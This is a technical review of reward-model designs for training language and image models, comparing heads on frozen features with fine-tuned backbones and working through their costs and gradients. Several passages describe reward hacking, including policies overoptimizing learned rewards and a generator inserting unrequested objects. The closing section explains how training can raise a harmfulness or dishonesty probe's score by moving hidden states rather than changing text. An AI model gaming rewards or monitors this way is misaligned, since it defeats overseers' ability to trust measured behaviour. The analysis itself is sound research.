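Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for both effects in preference training. They trained three kinds of reward model from Gemma 2B, an open Google model already tuned to follow instructions, on up to 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The first had a frozen backbone and a nonlinear head. The second was an ordinary reward model tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The third was their own design, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), also tuned with LoRA.

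The table shows the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly. The Unified-Feedback test uses held-out pairs from the same collection the models were trained on. The other two tests use data from outside that collection. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

| Test | Reward model | 8,000 training pairs | 40,000 | 400,000 |
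|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | Frozen | 62.2 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| | Tuned | 66.1 | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| | GRM | 69.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | Frozen | 68.8 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| | Tuned | 65.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| | GRM | 71.9 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | Frozen | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| | Tuned | 67.7 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| | GRM | 69.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 |

The results are clear evidence that the frozen head underfits. With fifty times as much data, it gained 1.6 points on the familiar test while the tuned model gained 6.0, so the gap between them grew from 3.9 to 8.3 points.

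The evidence that fine-tuning distorts the features is weaker. With 8,000 preference pairs, the head on frozen features beat the tuned model by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, but the two scored almost the same on MT-Bench. Yang, Ding and colleagues attribute the HHH-Alignment gap to distorted features. With 40,000 pairs, the tuned model scored higher on both benchmarks, so if fine-tuning did distort the features, the additional data more than made up for it.

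GRM is a compromise between freezing the backbone and tuning it freely. It keeps the language model's original output layer next to the reward head, so both read the same hidden states, and trains them on a combined loss:

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

The text loss rewards the model for still being able to generate the chosen response:

−log σ(β log π(y_c | x))

Here π(y_c | x) is the probability that the original output layer gives the chosen response, and β is 0.1. The weight α is only 0.01, but the text loss can be large. If the logarithm of a response's probability is −200, the text loss is about 20 and contributes 0.2 to the total, which is comparable with the reward loss on an ordinary pair. The backbone can adapt to preferences, but the total loss includes a penalty if its states become useless for generating text.

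Yang, Ding and colleagues derived this loss from an adversarial objective, in which the reward model fits the preferences while limiting how much reward a policy could gain by optimizing against it, with the usual KL penalty. Substituting the exact formula for the optimal policy produces two text-generation terms. The first is the DPO loss, and the second raises the probability of chosen responses. In that derivation the reward completely determines the policy. GRM replaces the policy with a separate output layer that only shares the hidden states, so the derivation motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that it works. The second term, which is simpler and needs only the chosen responses, gave the best results with 40,000 pairs and is the one in the table.

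The experiments support GRM better than the derivation does. GRM beat both alternatives on every test and at every data size, and its lead over ordinary tuning was larger on HHH-Alignment than on the familiar test. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 pairs, a GRM with a linear head scored 78.3% on RewardBench, against 68.2% for ordinary tuning. With 400,000 pairs, the scores were 79.5% and 76.3%. GRM also helped without LoRA, raising the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 84.7% to 87.0% when all the weights were trained.

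Yang, Ding and colleagues also checked for overoptimization, using a gold reward model to label 20,000 pairs and to judge the results. When they used reward models based on Mistral to pick the best of up to 405 responses, GRM's picks reached an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model's picks. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the gold score soon fell with the ordinary reward models even as the learned reward kept rising, while with GRM both rose. Keeping the hidden states close to their original function therefore seems to give much of the benefit on unfamiliar data that people hope to get from freezing, without the underfitting.

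### Heads on stored embeddings

Frozen features don't change, so developers can compute them once, store them, and train as many heads on them as they like. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward model research should work this way. It calls the stored hidden states "embeddings".

The experiments used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, 40,000 for each task. Three language models each wrote ten responses per prompt, and Gemma 2B turned each prompt-response pair into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The heads trained on these embeddings were a three-layer neural network with fewer than 600,000 parameters and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The baselines were reward models fine-tuned from GPT-2 and, with LoRA, from Gemma 2B itself.

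Gold reward models supplied the preferences, so the experimenters could control both the number of labelled pairs, from 500 to 10,000, and the share of wrong labels, from about 5% to about 45%. The results depended on the task and the labels:

- The heads on embeddings beat the GPT-2 reward models in every setting.
- On the harmlessness data they matched the fine-tuned Gemma reward models.
- On the helpfulness data they fell behind Gemma, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels.
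- With few pairs or very noisy labels, they did as well as the fine-tuned models or better.

These results fit the pattern in Yang, Ding and colleagues' table. When 45% of labels are wrong, a reward model with many adjustable weights can memorize the errors, and a small head has less capacity to do so. Harmlessness may also be easier to read from a general-purpose embedding than helpfulness, since a refusal or a dangerous topic is more conspicuous than a subtle flaw in useful advice. The experiments don't test that explanation.

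On an older data-center GPU, training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000 took 33 seconds for the neural network head and 4,755 seconds (79 minutes) for the fine-tuned Gemma model. LightGBM took 8 seconds on a CPU. These times leave out the pass through Gemma that produces the embeddings. *Reusing Embeddings* assumes that pass adds no computation, because a language model already computes its hidden states as it writes. That holds only when the same model writes the response and supplies the features. In the paper's experiments, Gemma 2B also embedded responses from Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, which requires an extra pass.

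Training a head on frozen features takes so little compute that researchers could repeat experiments on a scale that fine-tuning seldom allows. Sun, Shen and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 heads in less than a day, on a single machine without a GPU, to check an earlier finding that averaging several reward models reduces overoptimization. Averaging ten heads helped, but less when nearly all the labels were correct. Sun and colleagues had used the same approach in their 2024 paper on the Bradley-Terry model, where more than 12,000 runs compared Bradley-Terry heads with ordinary classifiers, which learn to predict whether a response won its comparison without seeing the other response.

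The main argument for using embeddings is thus that they speed up research. *Reusing Embeddings* acknowledges that fine-tuning can give better reward models when labels are plentiful and clean, and that falling computing costs may make its proposal obsolete.

### Gemini Nano and the limit of a small head

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used frozen features for a different reason in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They were studying which pairs of responses to show to annotators, which required retraining a reward model after every batch of 32 comparisons. Their reward models passed the last-layer embedding of Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to a head with two hidden layers of 128 units. A stop-gradient prevented training from changing the backbone.

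Because a head is so small, they could train ten on the same embedding and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Their best method chose each pair of responses by drawing one head at random, taking the response it scored highest among 100 candidates, and then doing the same with another head, so both responses had some chance of being the best. With about 3,000 comparisons, this method reached the quality that 30,000 ordinary comparisons gave.

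Dwaracherla and colleagues trained the heads on Nano's features to imitate the preferences of a simulated annotator, a fully tuned reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The heads learned enough to pick responses that the simulator preferred to Nano's usual ones, but the improvement levelled off as comparisons accumulated. They relate this to the capacity of the reward model, and write that training its backbone too could improve performance.

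That explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not train Nano's backbone for comparison. At least two other parts of the set-up could have flattened the curves. The heads trained on only the latest 3,200 comparisons, so older feedback dropped out. The final choice was also always among 100 responses from an unchanged Nano, which limits what even a perfect reward model could achieve.

### A reward model that reads an image generator

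Developers usually score generated images with a vision-language model, which takes images and text. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead built a reward model, DiNa-LRM, on the hidden states of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DiNa-LRM's head reads several of the generator's layers and uses attention to pick out relevant parts of the image and the prompt.

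Image generators of this kind learn by removing noise from pictures, so their features work best on slightly noisy input. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise before scoring, and train the reward model to be less certain when there is more of it. With t for the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), the probability that a person prefers the first picture is

Φ(gap / √(2s)), where s = 2t² + 0.01

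The gap is the difference between the two scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which serves the same purpose as σ in the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 0.2 means a 92% preference for the higher-scoring picture when the pictures are clean, but only about 60% at t = 0.4, the level Liu and colleagues normally use for scoring.

They trained on about 800,000 comparisons and averaged accuracy over four test sets.

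| Reward model | Backbone | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model, 7 billion parameters | 74.8 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model, 7 billion | 72.8 |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Image generator, 2 billion | 72.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | Image generator, 2 billion | 71.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, frozen backbone | Image generator, 2 billion | 70.3 |
| Best earlier reward model on an image generator | Image generator | 61.7 |

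Liu and colleagues tune the backbone of the standard DiNa-LRM with LoRA, and freezing it lowers average accuracy by 1.2 points. That is much less than the 8.3 points lost in the Gemma experiment, even though DiNa-LRM was trained on twice as many comparisons, which should have favored tuning. The head is probably part of the reason, because it uses several layers and every part of the image, while a typical text head uses one vector from the last layer. Using 20 of the generator's layers instead of 12 raised accuracy by 1.3 points, about as much as tuning did.

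DiNa-LRM trails the best vision-language model by 2 to 3 points but takes fewer computing resources to use in training. It scores the generator's compressed representation without first decoding a full picture. A training step used about half as much memory as one with HPSv3. But after long training, the generator began to exploit the reward, for example by inserting objects nobody had asked for.

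### Where the balance lies in late 2026

With the same data, tuning the backbone still gives higher accuracy than training a head on frozen features. But newer experiments show that part of the gap comes from reading the wrong layer and training on unsuitable pairs, both of which a developer can easily fix.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained linear heads on Qwen3-VL, an open family of vision-language models. They needed no annotator for most of their training pairs. They took an image caption from the web as the better response and made a worse one by changing a detail, such as "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence". They compared training on these pairs with training on RLAIF-V, a dataset of ordinary responses with preference labels from AI models, using 15,000 pairs and a 2-billion-parameter backbone in each case.

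| Training pairs | What they trained | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Backbone and head | 61.3 | 72.7 |
| Edited captions | Head only | 57.4 | 74.7 |

The first column covers five categories and omits one in which the heads mostly responded to length, so accuracy was nearly 100% with one backbone and 19% with another. The second column omits test items that overlap with RLAIF-V.

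When both were trained on the same RLAIF-V pairs, a head on a frozen backbone scored 6.9 points lower than a fully trained reward model on the first benchmark and 5.5 points lower on the second. Training the head on edited captions instead closed less than half of the gap on the first benchmark, but raised its score above the fully trained model's on the second. An edited caption differs from the original in one fact, so the head can't succeed by learning to recognize style or length. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the captions were longer than the RLAIF-V responses and each figure comes from a single run.

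The choice of layer mattered about as much. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, a head that read the sixth layer from the top scored 63.3% on the five categories, while one that read the last layer scored 57.5%. Li and colleagues chose the layer using this same benchmark, which inflates the gain. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points. The last layer was not the best in any of the four model sizes they tested. It has to prepare the next token, so it may discard information that is useful for judging the whole response. Yang, Ding and colleagues used the last layer, as did Dwaracherla and colleagues, so their frozen heads may have scored lower than heads on an earlier layer of the same backbones would have.

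Reading more layers doesn't always close the gap. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) tested a related task, checking whether a text meets a stated requirement. Its linear probes received the final token's state from every layer of a frozen Qwen3 model, or 92,160 numbers for the 4-billion-parameter version. A fine-tuned verifier beat them on all four benchmarks. Some of the probes had little more than 100 training examples for that many inputs, so overfitting may explain part of the gap.

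A linear head also misses things that the backbone can work out by writing. On a third benchmark, MMRB2, Li and colleagues' head on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 59.9%, while the same backbone scored 64.6% when prompted to write out a judgment of the two responses. The head still takes less compute to score thousands of responses, because writing a judgment takes many more steps than a single pass.

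Frozen features do make training more predictable. For a linear head with a penalty λ on its squared weights, the loss has exactly one minimum, where

λw = average of σ(−w · z) z

and z is again the pair difference. The factor σ(−w · z) is the probability that the head still gives to the wrong answer, so difficult pairs influence the weights most. Any sound optimizer ends up near the same head. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, penalty and score scale, and choosing the best one changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points. Fine-tuning a backbone has no such guarantee, and *Reusing Embeddings* found that results varied more from run to run when the backbone was trainable.

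With tens of thousands of reliable pairs, tuning the backbone is more accurate, preferably with something like GRM's text loss to protect the features. GRM also did better than frozen features with 8,000 pairs, so much of the reputation of frozen features on unfamiliar data comes from comparisons with careless tuning. A head on frozen features is more attractive when labels are few or noisy, when developers need to retrain it often, or when the backbone has to run anyway.

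All these comparisons measure accuracy on fixed pairs, which is only part of what a reward model needs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary for good results in RLHF but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the training set-up. Li and colleagues, for example, retrained a head on frozen features using the policy's own successes and failures, and its score on VL-RewardBench fell from 66.9% to 61.5%. But when the retrained head picked the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned objects missing from the image was 5.1 points lower than in the policy's default output, an improvement the original head had not achieved. Li and colleagues used the same measure of missing objects to label the training captions, so the result doesn't show that the captions became more accurate in other ways.

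## How many trainable parameters does the head need, and what does each design cost to run?

Reward heads range from a few thousand trainable parameters to tens of millions. On narrow tasks with clear labels, heads at the lower end have matched or beaten fine-tuned reward models with billions of trainable parameters. The compute needed to run each design depends mainly on how many times a large network has to process each response. The head adds almost no compute, and one that reads features from the reference model or the policy can often reuse a forward pass that the training loop already makes.

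### Counting the parameters

The example backbone here has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, like Llama 3.1 8B. A linear head has one weight for each input number, plus a constant called the bias. A head with a hidden layer has a weight for each pair of input and hidden unit, a bias for each hidden unit, and a final set of weights that combines the units' outputs into a score.

Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, requires storing about four numbers per trained weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*). At four bytes per number, that is about 16 bytes per weight.

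| What developers train | Arithmetic | Parameters | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on one state | 4,096 + 1 | 4,097 | 66 KB |
| Gated linear head on all layers (SWIFT) | 2 × 32 × 4,096 + 2 | 262,146 | 4.2 MB |
| Head with 1,024 hidden units on h_x and h_y | 1,024 × (2 × 4,096 + 1) + 1,025 | 8,390,657 | 134 MB |
| The same, with h_y − h_x appended | 1,024 × (3 × 4,096 + 1) + 1,025 | 12,584,961 | 201 MB |
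| Cross-attention module of width 2,048 | 4 × 4,096 × 2,048 | 33,554,432 | 537 MB |
| The whole backbone | 32 × 12 × 4,096² | about 6.4 billion | 103 GB |

Appending the difference adds 4.2 million weights but, by the algebra above, doesn't let the head compute any new functions. Cross-attention uses one set of vectors to select information from another, and R2M uses it to bring the policy's states into its reward model. The count for cross-attention includes its four matrices but not biases. The last row assumes a classic layer design and excludes the token embeddings. A real reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B has about 7.5 billion parameters.

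### Q-Probe: 4,096 weights

*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of a linear head on a frozen language model. For each prompt, the model wrote 48 answers, the head scored them, and the method sampled one with probability proportional to e^(score/β). As the number of answers grows, this approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The head took seconds to train, but each reply requires generating 48 answers instead of one.

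Their first task was programming, where automatic tests show whether an answer is right. The head read the 26th layer of Code Llama 7B and learned from 464 problems. On 500 new problems, a single random answer passed the tests 29% of the time, and an answer chosen with the best head passed 46% of the time. With only 50 training problems, the head reached about 40%. A reward model that the same team fine-tuned with LoRA reached 34% when it chose among 48 answers. It read the last layer instead, which may explain part of why it did worse than the head.

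The training objective mattered as much as the size of the head. Heads trained to predict whether each program would pass reached only 38% to 40%. The best head learned from groups of answers to the same problem, with an objective that raised the chance of picking a correct one. Li, Jelassi and colleagues found that the other heads had used much of their capacity to recognize which problems were hard. Difficulty is a prompt term, the same for every answer to a problem, so it can't help choose among them.

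The next experiment used human preferences, with 200,336 pairs from three datasets and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A linear head reached its best results with only 20% of the pairs, about 40,000. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with the preferred answers in the data.

| System | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9 |
| Starting model with a linear head | 50.1 |
| Model fine-tuned with KTO | 51.5 |
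| KTO model with a linear head | 55.0 |

KTO fine-tunes the policy on answers labelled good or bad. A head on the fine-tuned model gave the best result, but switching models changed both the sampled answers and the features, so the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model's hidden states are better for judging answers. The KTO model writes better answers even without a head, and adding the head improved its result by only about 3.5 points, compared with 12 for the starting model. Isolating the effect of the features would require scoring the same set of answers with both models' states, which this experiment didn't do.

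### SparseRM: 256 chosen directions

A head also needs fewer parameters if its input is smaller. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces each hidden state to 256 numbers before training a head with 512 hidden units. Calculated as in the table, that head has 132,097 parameters.

They chose the 256 numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state z as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

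z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is its activation. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct z while a penalty keeps most activations at zero on any given text. Other researchers had already trained and published such autoencoders for the Gemma and Llama models in the experiments.

The selection has three steps:

1. Run the chosen and rejected responses through the frozen model, and take the last token's state at one intermediate layer.
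2. For each direction, find the share of chosen responses in which it is active, and subtract the share of rejected responses in which it is active.
3. Keep the 128 directions with the largest positive gaps and the 128 with the largest negative gaps.

A direction that is active in 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones has a gap of 0.4. The head receives the product z · d for each selected direction rather than the direction's activation, so scoring a new response requires only the 256 stored directions and not the autoencoder. The product also keeps more information than the activation because it is rarely exactly zero.

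Liu, Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B to compare several inputs, with about 1,000 training examples per task. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each head ranked correctly.

| What the head received | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (attacks) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Autoencoder activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
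| The full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

SparseRM trained under 1% as many parameters as the reward models that Liu, Li and colleagues compared it with, which they tuned with LoRA on the same small datasets. It was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat most of them on the other two tasks. However, random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of it, so the autoencoder accounts for only a small part of its accuracy. The two responses are also easy to tell apart on these tasks, and datasets of 1,000 examples favor small heads.

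The full hidden state did at least as well as the selected directions on all three tests. This is unsurprising, because multiplying z by 256 fixed directions is a linear step that a wider first layer could learn. The argument for selecting directions is that the head might generalize better to new text. Liu, Li and colleagues used each head to filter training pairs that the policy had generated, then trained the policy on the remaining pairs. The policy's final score on SafeRLHF was 79.9% with SparseRM's filter, 78.7% with the dense head's and 78.1% with no filter. The difference between the two heads is 12 of 1,000 test items, and the differences on the other tasks were smaller, so the evidence that selecting directions makes the head more robust is weak.

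### SWIFT: a gated score for every token

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, kept the trained part linear but had it read every layer at every token of the response. Their head, SWIFT, joins a token's states from all layers into one long vector h_t, from which it computes two numbers:

gate: g_t = σ(a · h_t + b)

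token reward: r_t = w · h_t + c

The score of the whole response is the average token reward, weighted by the gates:

R = (g₁r₁ + … + g_T r_T) / (g₁ + … + g_T)

Suppose three tokens have rewards 1, −1 and 3, and gates 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average would be 1, but SWIFT's score is 2.4, because the third token has most of the weight. The gates also make the score a nonlinear function of the states, so SWIFT can ignore a token in one response and count it heavily in another, which a linear head on averaged states can't do. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing the gates lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 54.8%. The most influential tokens were often numbers, the word "answer" and the marker that ends the response.

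The weight vectors a and w have 32 × 4,096 numbers each, which accounts for all but two of the 262,146 parameters in the table. Guo and colleagues report about 270,000 for Llama 3.1 8B because they also include the embedding layer.

For each dataset, Guo and colleagues had the language model write eight answers to each of 6,000 questions, and labelled every answer as correct or incorrect. They trained SWIFT on these 48,000 labelled answers and tested it on picking the best of several new answers to each of 500 test questions. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model picked a correct answer from 64 written by Llama 3.1 8B. Skywork and Eurus are reward models with 7.5 and 7.1 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus further on the same answers they used to train SWIFT.

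| Dataset | Single answer | SWIFT | Skywork | Fine-tuned Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.4 | 90.6 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 69.8 |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 47.6 | 85.0 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.2 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |

SWIFT won clearly on three datasets and came within about two points of the best score on two others. The sixth dataset, of coin-flip puzzles, separates the reward models less, since even Skywork scored 97.4%. On MATH, SWIFT's score rose from 59.4% with 16 candidate answers to 62.6% with 64, while fine-tuned Eurus fell from 53.0% to 50.2%. A larger pool is more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly, and SWIFT seems to have given fewer wrong answers high scores.

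These are impressive results for so small a head, but the test was narrower than ordinary reward modelling. Skywork has to score answers of many kinds from many models, whereas SWIFT was trained on the same model's answers to the same kind of question. Fine-tuned Eurus is a fairer comparison, but Guo and colleagues tuned it with very small LoRA matrices, and it processes the text with its own backbone, so it differs from SWIFT in its source of information as well as its number of trained weights. The labels were also nearly free of error, unlike human preferences.

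Even 262,146 parameters may be more than the task needs. A version of SWIFT that reads only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 has 32,770 parameters and averaged 74.5% over the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for the full version.

### When a larger head overfits

Even a linear head can overfit. Suppose there are 1,000 preference pairs whose differences z are linearly independent, as is likely in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Then some weight vector w satisfies w · z = 1 for every pair, so a linear head can rank all the training pairs correctly even if their labels are random, in which case it would be useless on new pairs. Guo and colleagues used 3,000 examples to train a linear classifier of answers on averaged hidden states, and it overfitted until they reduced each state to 50 numbers.

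Extra layers add to the risk of overfitting. In the preference experiments, Li, Jelassi and colleagues found that heads with two or three layers did worse than a linear head, which they attributed to overfitting. However, they trained every head for 150 passes through the data, and the larger ones might have done better with fewer. Three-layer heads also overfit to the type of problem in another of their tests, which used GPT-3.5 as the language model and took features from a separate OpenAI embedding model. These heads scored 2 points higher than linear heads on new problems from the same collection, but 1 to 7 points lower on a different collection.

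Larger heads sometimes help. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trained heads to judge questions about research papers on top of a frozen 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b. Small transformer heads, which used the states of the last 50 tokens, did better than an ordinary multilayer head. They take 300 MB of memory, enough for up to 150 million weights at two bytes each. A head can also be too weak to use its features well, as in *OR Else*, where the small head ranked barely 60% of its own training pairs correctly.

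If accuracy is high on the training pairs but much lower on pairs from unseen prompts, the head is overfitting. The remedies are to use fewer inputs, penalize the weights more strongly, or stop training earlier. Guo and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and stopped when the loss on it hadn't improved for three passes. If accuracy is low on both sets, a larger head or a different layer may help. More training pairs reduce the risk that a larger head will overfit, while noisy labels increase it.

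### What it costs to produce a score

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much computation and memory training takes, and a worse guide to how much the model needs in use. In the example model, rank-16 LoRA matrices on the four attention matrices of each layer have 16.8 million parameters, exactly half as many as the cross-attention module. But training them requires carrying gradients back through all 32 layers and storing intermediate results for every token, while training a module on top of a frozen backbone requires neither. Huang and colleagues say they update only R2M's head during policy training partly because retraining the whole reward model as well would take too much computation.

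To estimate the computation needed for scoring, suppose one step of policy training uses 64 prompts and eight responses to each. Each prompt has 50 tokens and each response has 200, so the batch contains 512 × 250 = 128,000 tokens. Suppose also that the policy and the reference model have 8 billion parameters each. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so one pass over the batch through either model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

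Before scoring the responses, each training step takes roughly as much computation as five forward passes. Writing the responses takes one, and the reference model takes another, because the KL penalty requires the reference model's probability for every token. Updating the policy takes three, since it needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and Besta and colleagues put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass. The computation that scoring adds depends on where the reward features come from.

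| Source of the score | Extra passes | Extra memory for the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model with 8 billion parameters | 1 | 16 GB |
| Head on a reference model already in use | 0 | 0 |
| Head on a reference model loaded only for this | 1 | 16 GB |
| Head on the policy's own states | 0 | 0 |

The memory figures assume two bytes per weight. Frozen models need no gradients or optimizer state, so they take far less memory than a model in training. The head with 8.4 million parameters adds 17 MB of memory and about 9 billion operations for the whole batch, which is 0.0004% of the operations in a pass. SWIFT has fewer parameters but needs more operations because it scores each of the 102,400 response tokens separately. Its total is still less than 0.003% of the operations in a pass.

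A head on existing states reduces the step from six passes to five, which saves about a sixth of the computation. It probably saves a smaller share of the time, because the policy writes its responses one token at a time, and this takes up more of the step's time than of its operations. The 16 GB saved may matter more when memory is short. R2M saves neither computation nor memory, because its reward model keeps its own backbone.

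The head can reuse hidden states that training already computes, but with some practical conditions. Developers who train without a KL penalty may have no reference model running. Those who do have one often store its weights at reduced precision to save memory, as Besta and colleagues note. This changes its hidden states slightly, so the head should be trained on states from the same reduced-precision copy. If the head reads the policy's states instead, the state at the last token is missing after generation, because the model stops without processing the end marker it has just produced. The forward pass in the policy update computes that state, but by then the update already needs the reward, so a head that reads the end marker requires processing one more token per response.

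Another way to reduce computation is to keep a separate reward model but make it small. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) fine-tunes models with 400 million parameters, which take about a twentieth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model for the same text. Separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, against 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. These figures are not directly comparable, because the small models take both responses as input together, while the large one scores each response alone. The small models are also less suited to policy training, because they produce a preference between two responses instead of a score for each. Comparing every pair among eight responses to a prompt takes 28 passes.

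### Storing features, and recomputing them

The policy generates new responses at every step, and a backbone has to process them whether the head reads the frozen reference model's features or the policy's own. Storing hidden states therefore saves computation only on texts that don't change, mainly the labelled preference pairs used to train the head.

Suppose there are 40,000 pairs, with the same lengths as before. The 80,000 responses and their prompts total 20 million tokens, and one pass through an 8-billion-parameter backbone takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the backbone is frozen, developers run this pass only once and store the last-token states of all the prompts and responses, which take up just under 1 GB at two bytes per number. Training the 8.4-million-parameter head on these states for ten epochs then takes about 1/8,000 as much computation as the backbone pass.

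Storage becomes a problem if the head reads more than the last token. For the same dataset, the states from all 32 layers at every token would take up 5.2 TB. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, keeps only the last token's states unless the user asks for the full sequence. SWIFT doesn't need to store every token's states when it scores new responses, because it can keep running totals of the gates and the gated rewards and discard each token's states as it goes. Training SWIFT repeatedly on the same responses still requires either storing all the states or recomputing them each time.

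If the features come from the policy, the stored states are out of date after the next update. Recomputing all 20 million tokens takes as much compute as 156 passes over a training batch, so doing it at every step would multiply the compute per step by about 32. Doing it once every 100 steps adds about 30%. Recomputing a sample of 1,000 pairs every ten steps adds about 8%, but a head that learns from only 1,000 current pairs has to be small or stay close to its previous weights to avoid overfitting.

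## Why does it matter for training whether the features can move?

When a reward head reads the policy's own hidden states, the average score can rise in two ways. The policy can write answers that score higher, or its hidden states can change so that the same answers score higher. Training on an attached score pushes for both. Detaching the score removes the direct push on the hidden states, but they still change as a side effect of training. A frozen reader, meaning a fixed head on a frozen backbone, always gives the same text the same score, although the policy can still learn to write texts that it scores too highly.

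### The two terms of the gradient

Write θ for the policy's weights, π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to a certain prompt, and s(y) for the score of that response. The expected score is

J = sum over y of π(y) s(y)

Training changes θ in the direction that increases J. If both π and s depend on θ, the product rule gives

∇J = sum of s(y) ∇π(y) + sum of π(y) ∇s(y)

Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), both sums are averages over the policy's own responses:

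∇J = average of s(y) ∇log π(y) + average of ∇s(y)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. The second term changes the score of a fixed response. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general rule for any loss that depends on the same weights as the random choices before it.

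Suppose the policy produces response A 60% of the time and response B 40% of the time, with scores of 1 and 0, so J is 0.60. An update raises A's probability to 61% and both scores by 0.02. J is now 0.61 × 1.02 + 0.39 × 0.02 = 0.63. Only 0.01 of the 0.03 increase comes from producing A more often, and the other 0.02 comes from higher scores for the same two responses.

Whether the second term exists depends on where the features come from and how the update treats the score.

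| What the head reads | First term | Second term | Can the score of a fixed text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference model | Yes | No | No |
| Policy, detached score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy, attached score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the head stays fixed and that developers who attach the score keep the policy gradient, though they don't have to. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) sample answers from the policy, score every token with a probe for harmfulness or dishonesty, and backpropagate the loss through those scores. Fel and colleagues describe this method as keeping both terms, but the loss given in the paper doesn't include the probability of the sampled answers, so apart from a KL penalty its gradient contains only the second term. The probes are "frozen" in the sense that their weights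 stay fixed, but the hidden states they read come from the policy and move during training.

### A higher score for the same words

Suppose a linear head has weights (1, 0), so it reads the first of two features and ignores the second. If an answer's hidden state is (0.2, 0.5), its score is 0.2. If training then changes the policy's hidden state for that answer to (0.9, 0.5), the score rises to 0.9, although the answer's text is the same. A frozen reference model still computes (0.2, 0.5) for the answer, so a head that reads its features still gives 0.2.

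With an attached score, training pushes for this kind of movement. The score is w · h, so its gradient with respect to the hidden state is w, which in the example is (1, 0), the direction in which the state moved. A real state won't move exactly along w, because the update changes weights rather than states, and the same weights process many texts. But a small enough step along the second term always raises the average score of the current answers, whether or not they are good.

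Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a general limit on how far a score can move:

change in score ≤ L × distance the state has moved

Here L is the largest change in score per unit of movement. For a linear head, it is the length of w, which is 1 in the example. The state moved by 0.7 and the score changed by 0.7, the maximum for that distance. Moving the same distance along the second feature would have left the score unchanged.

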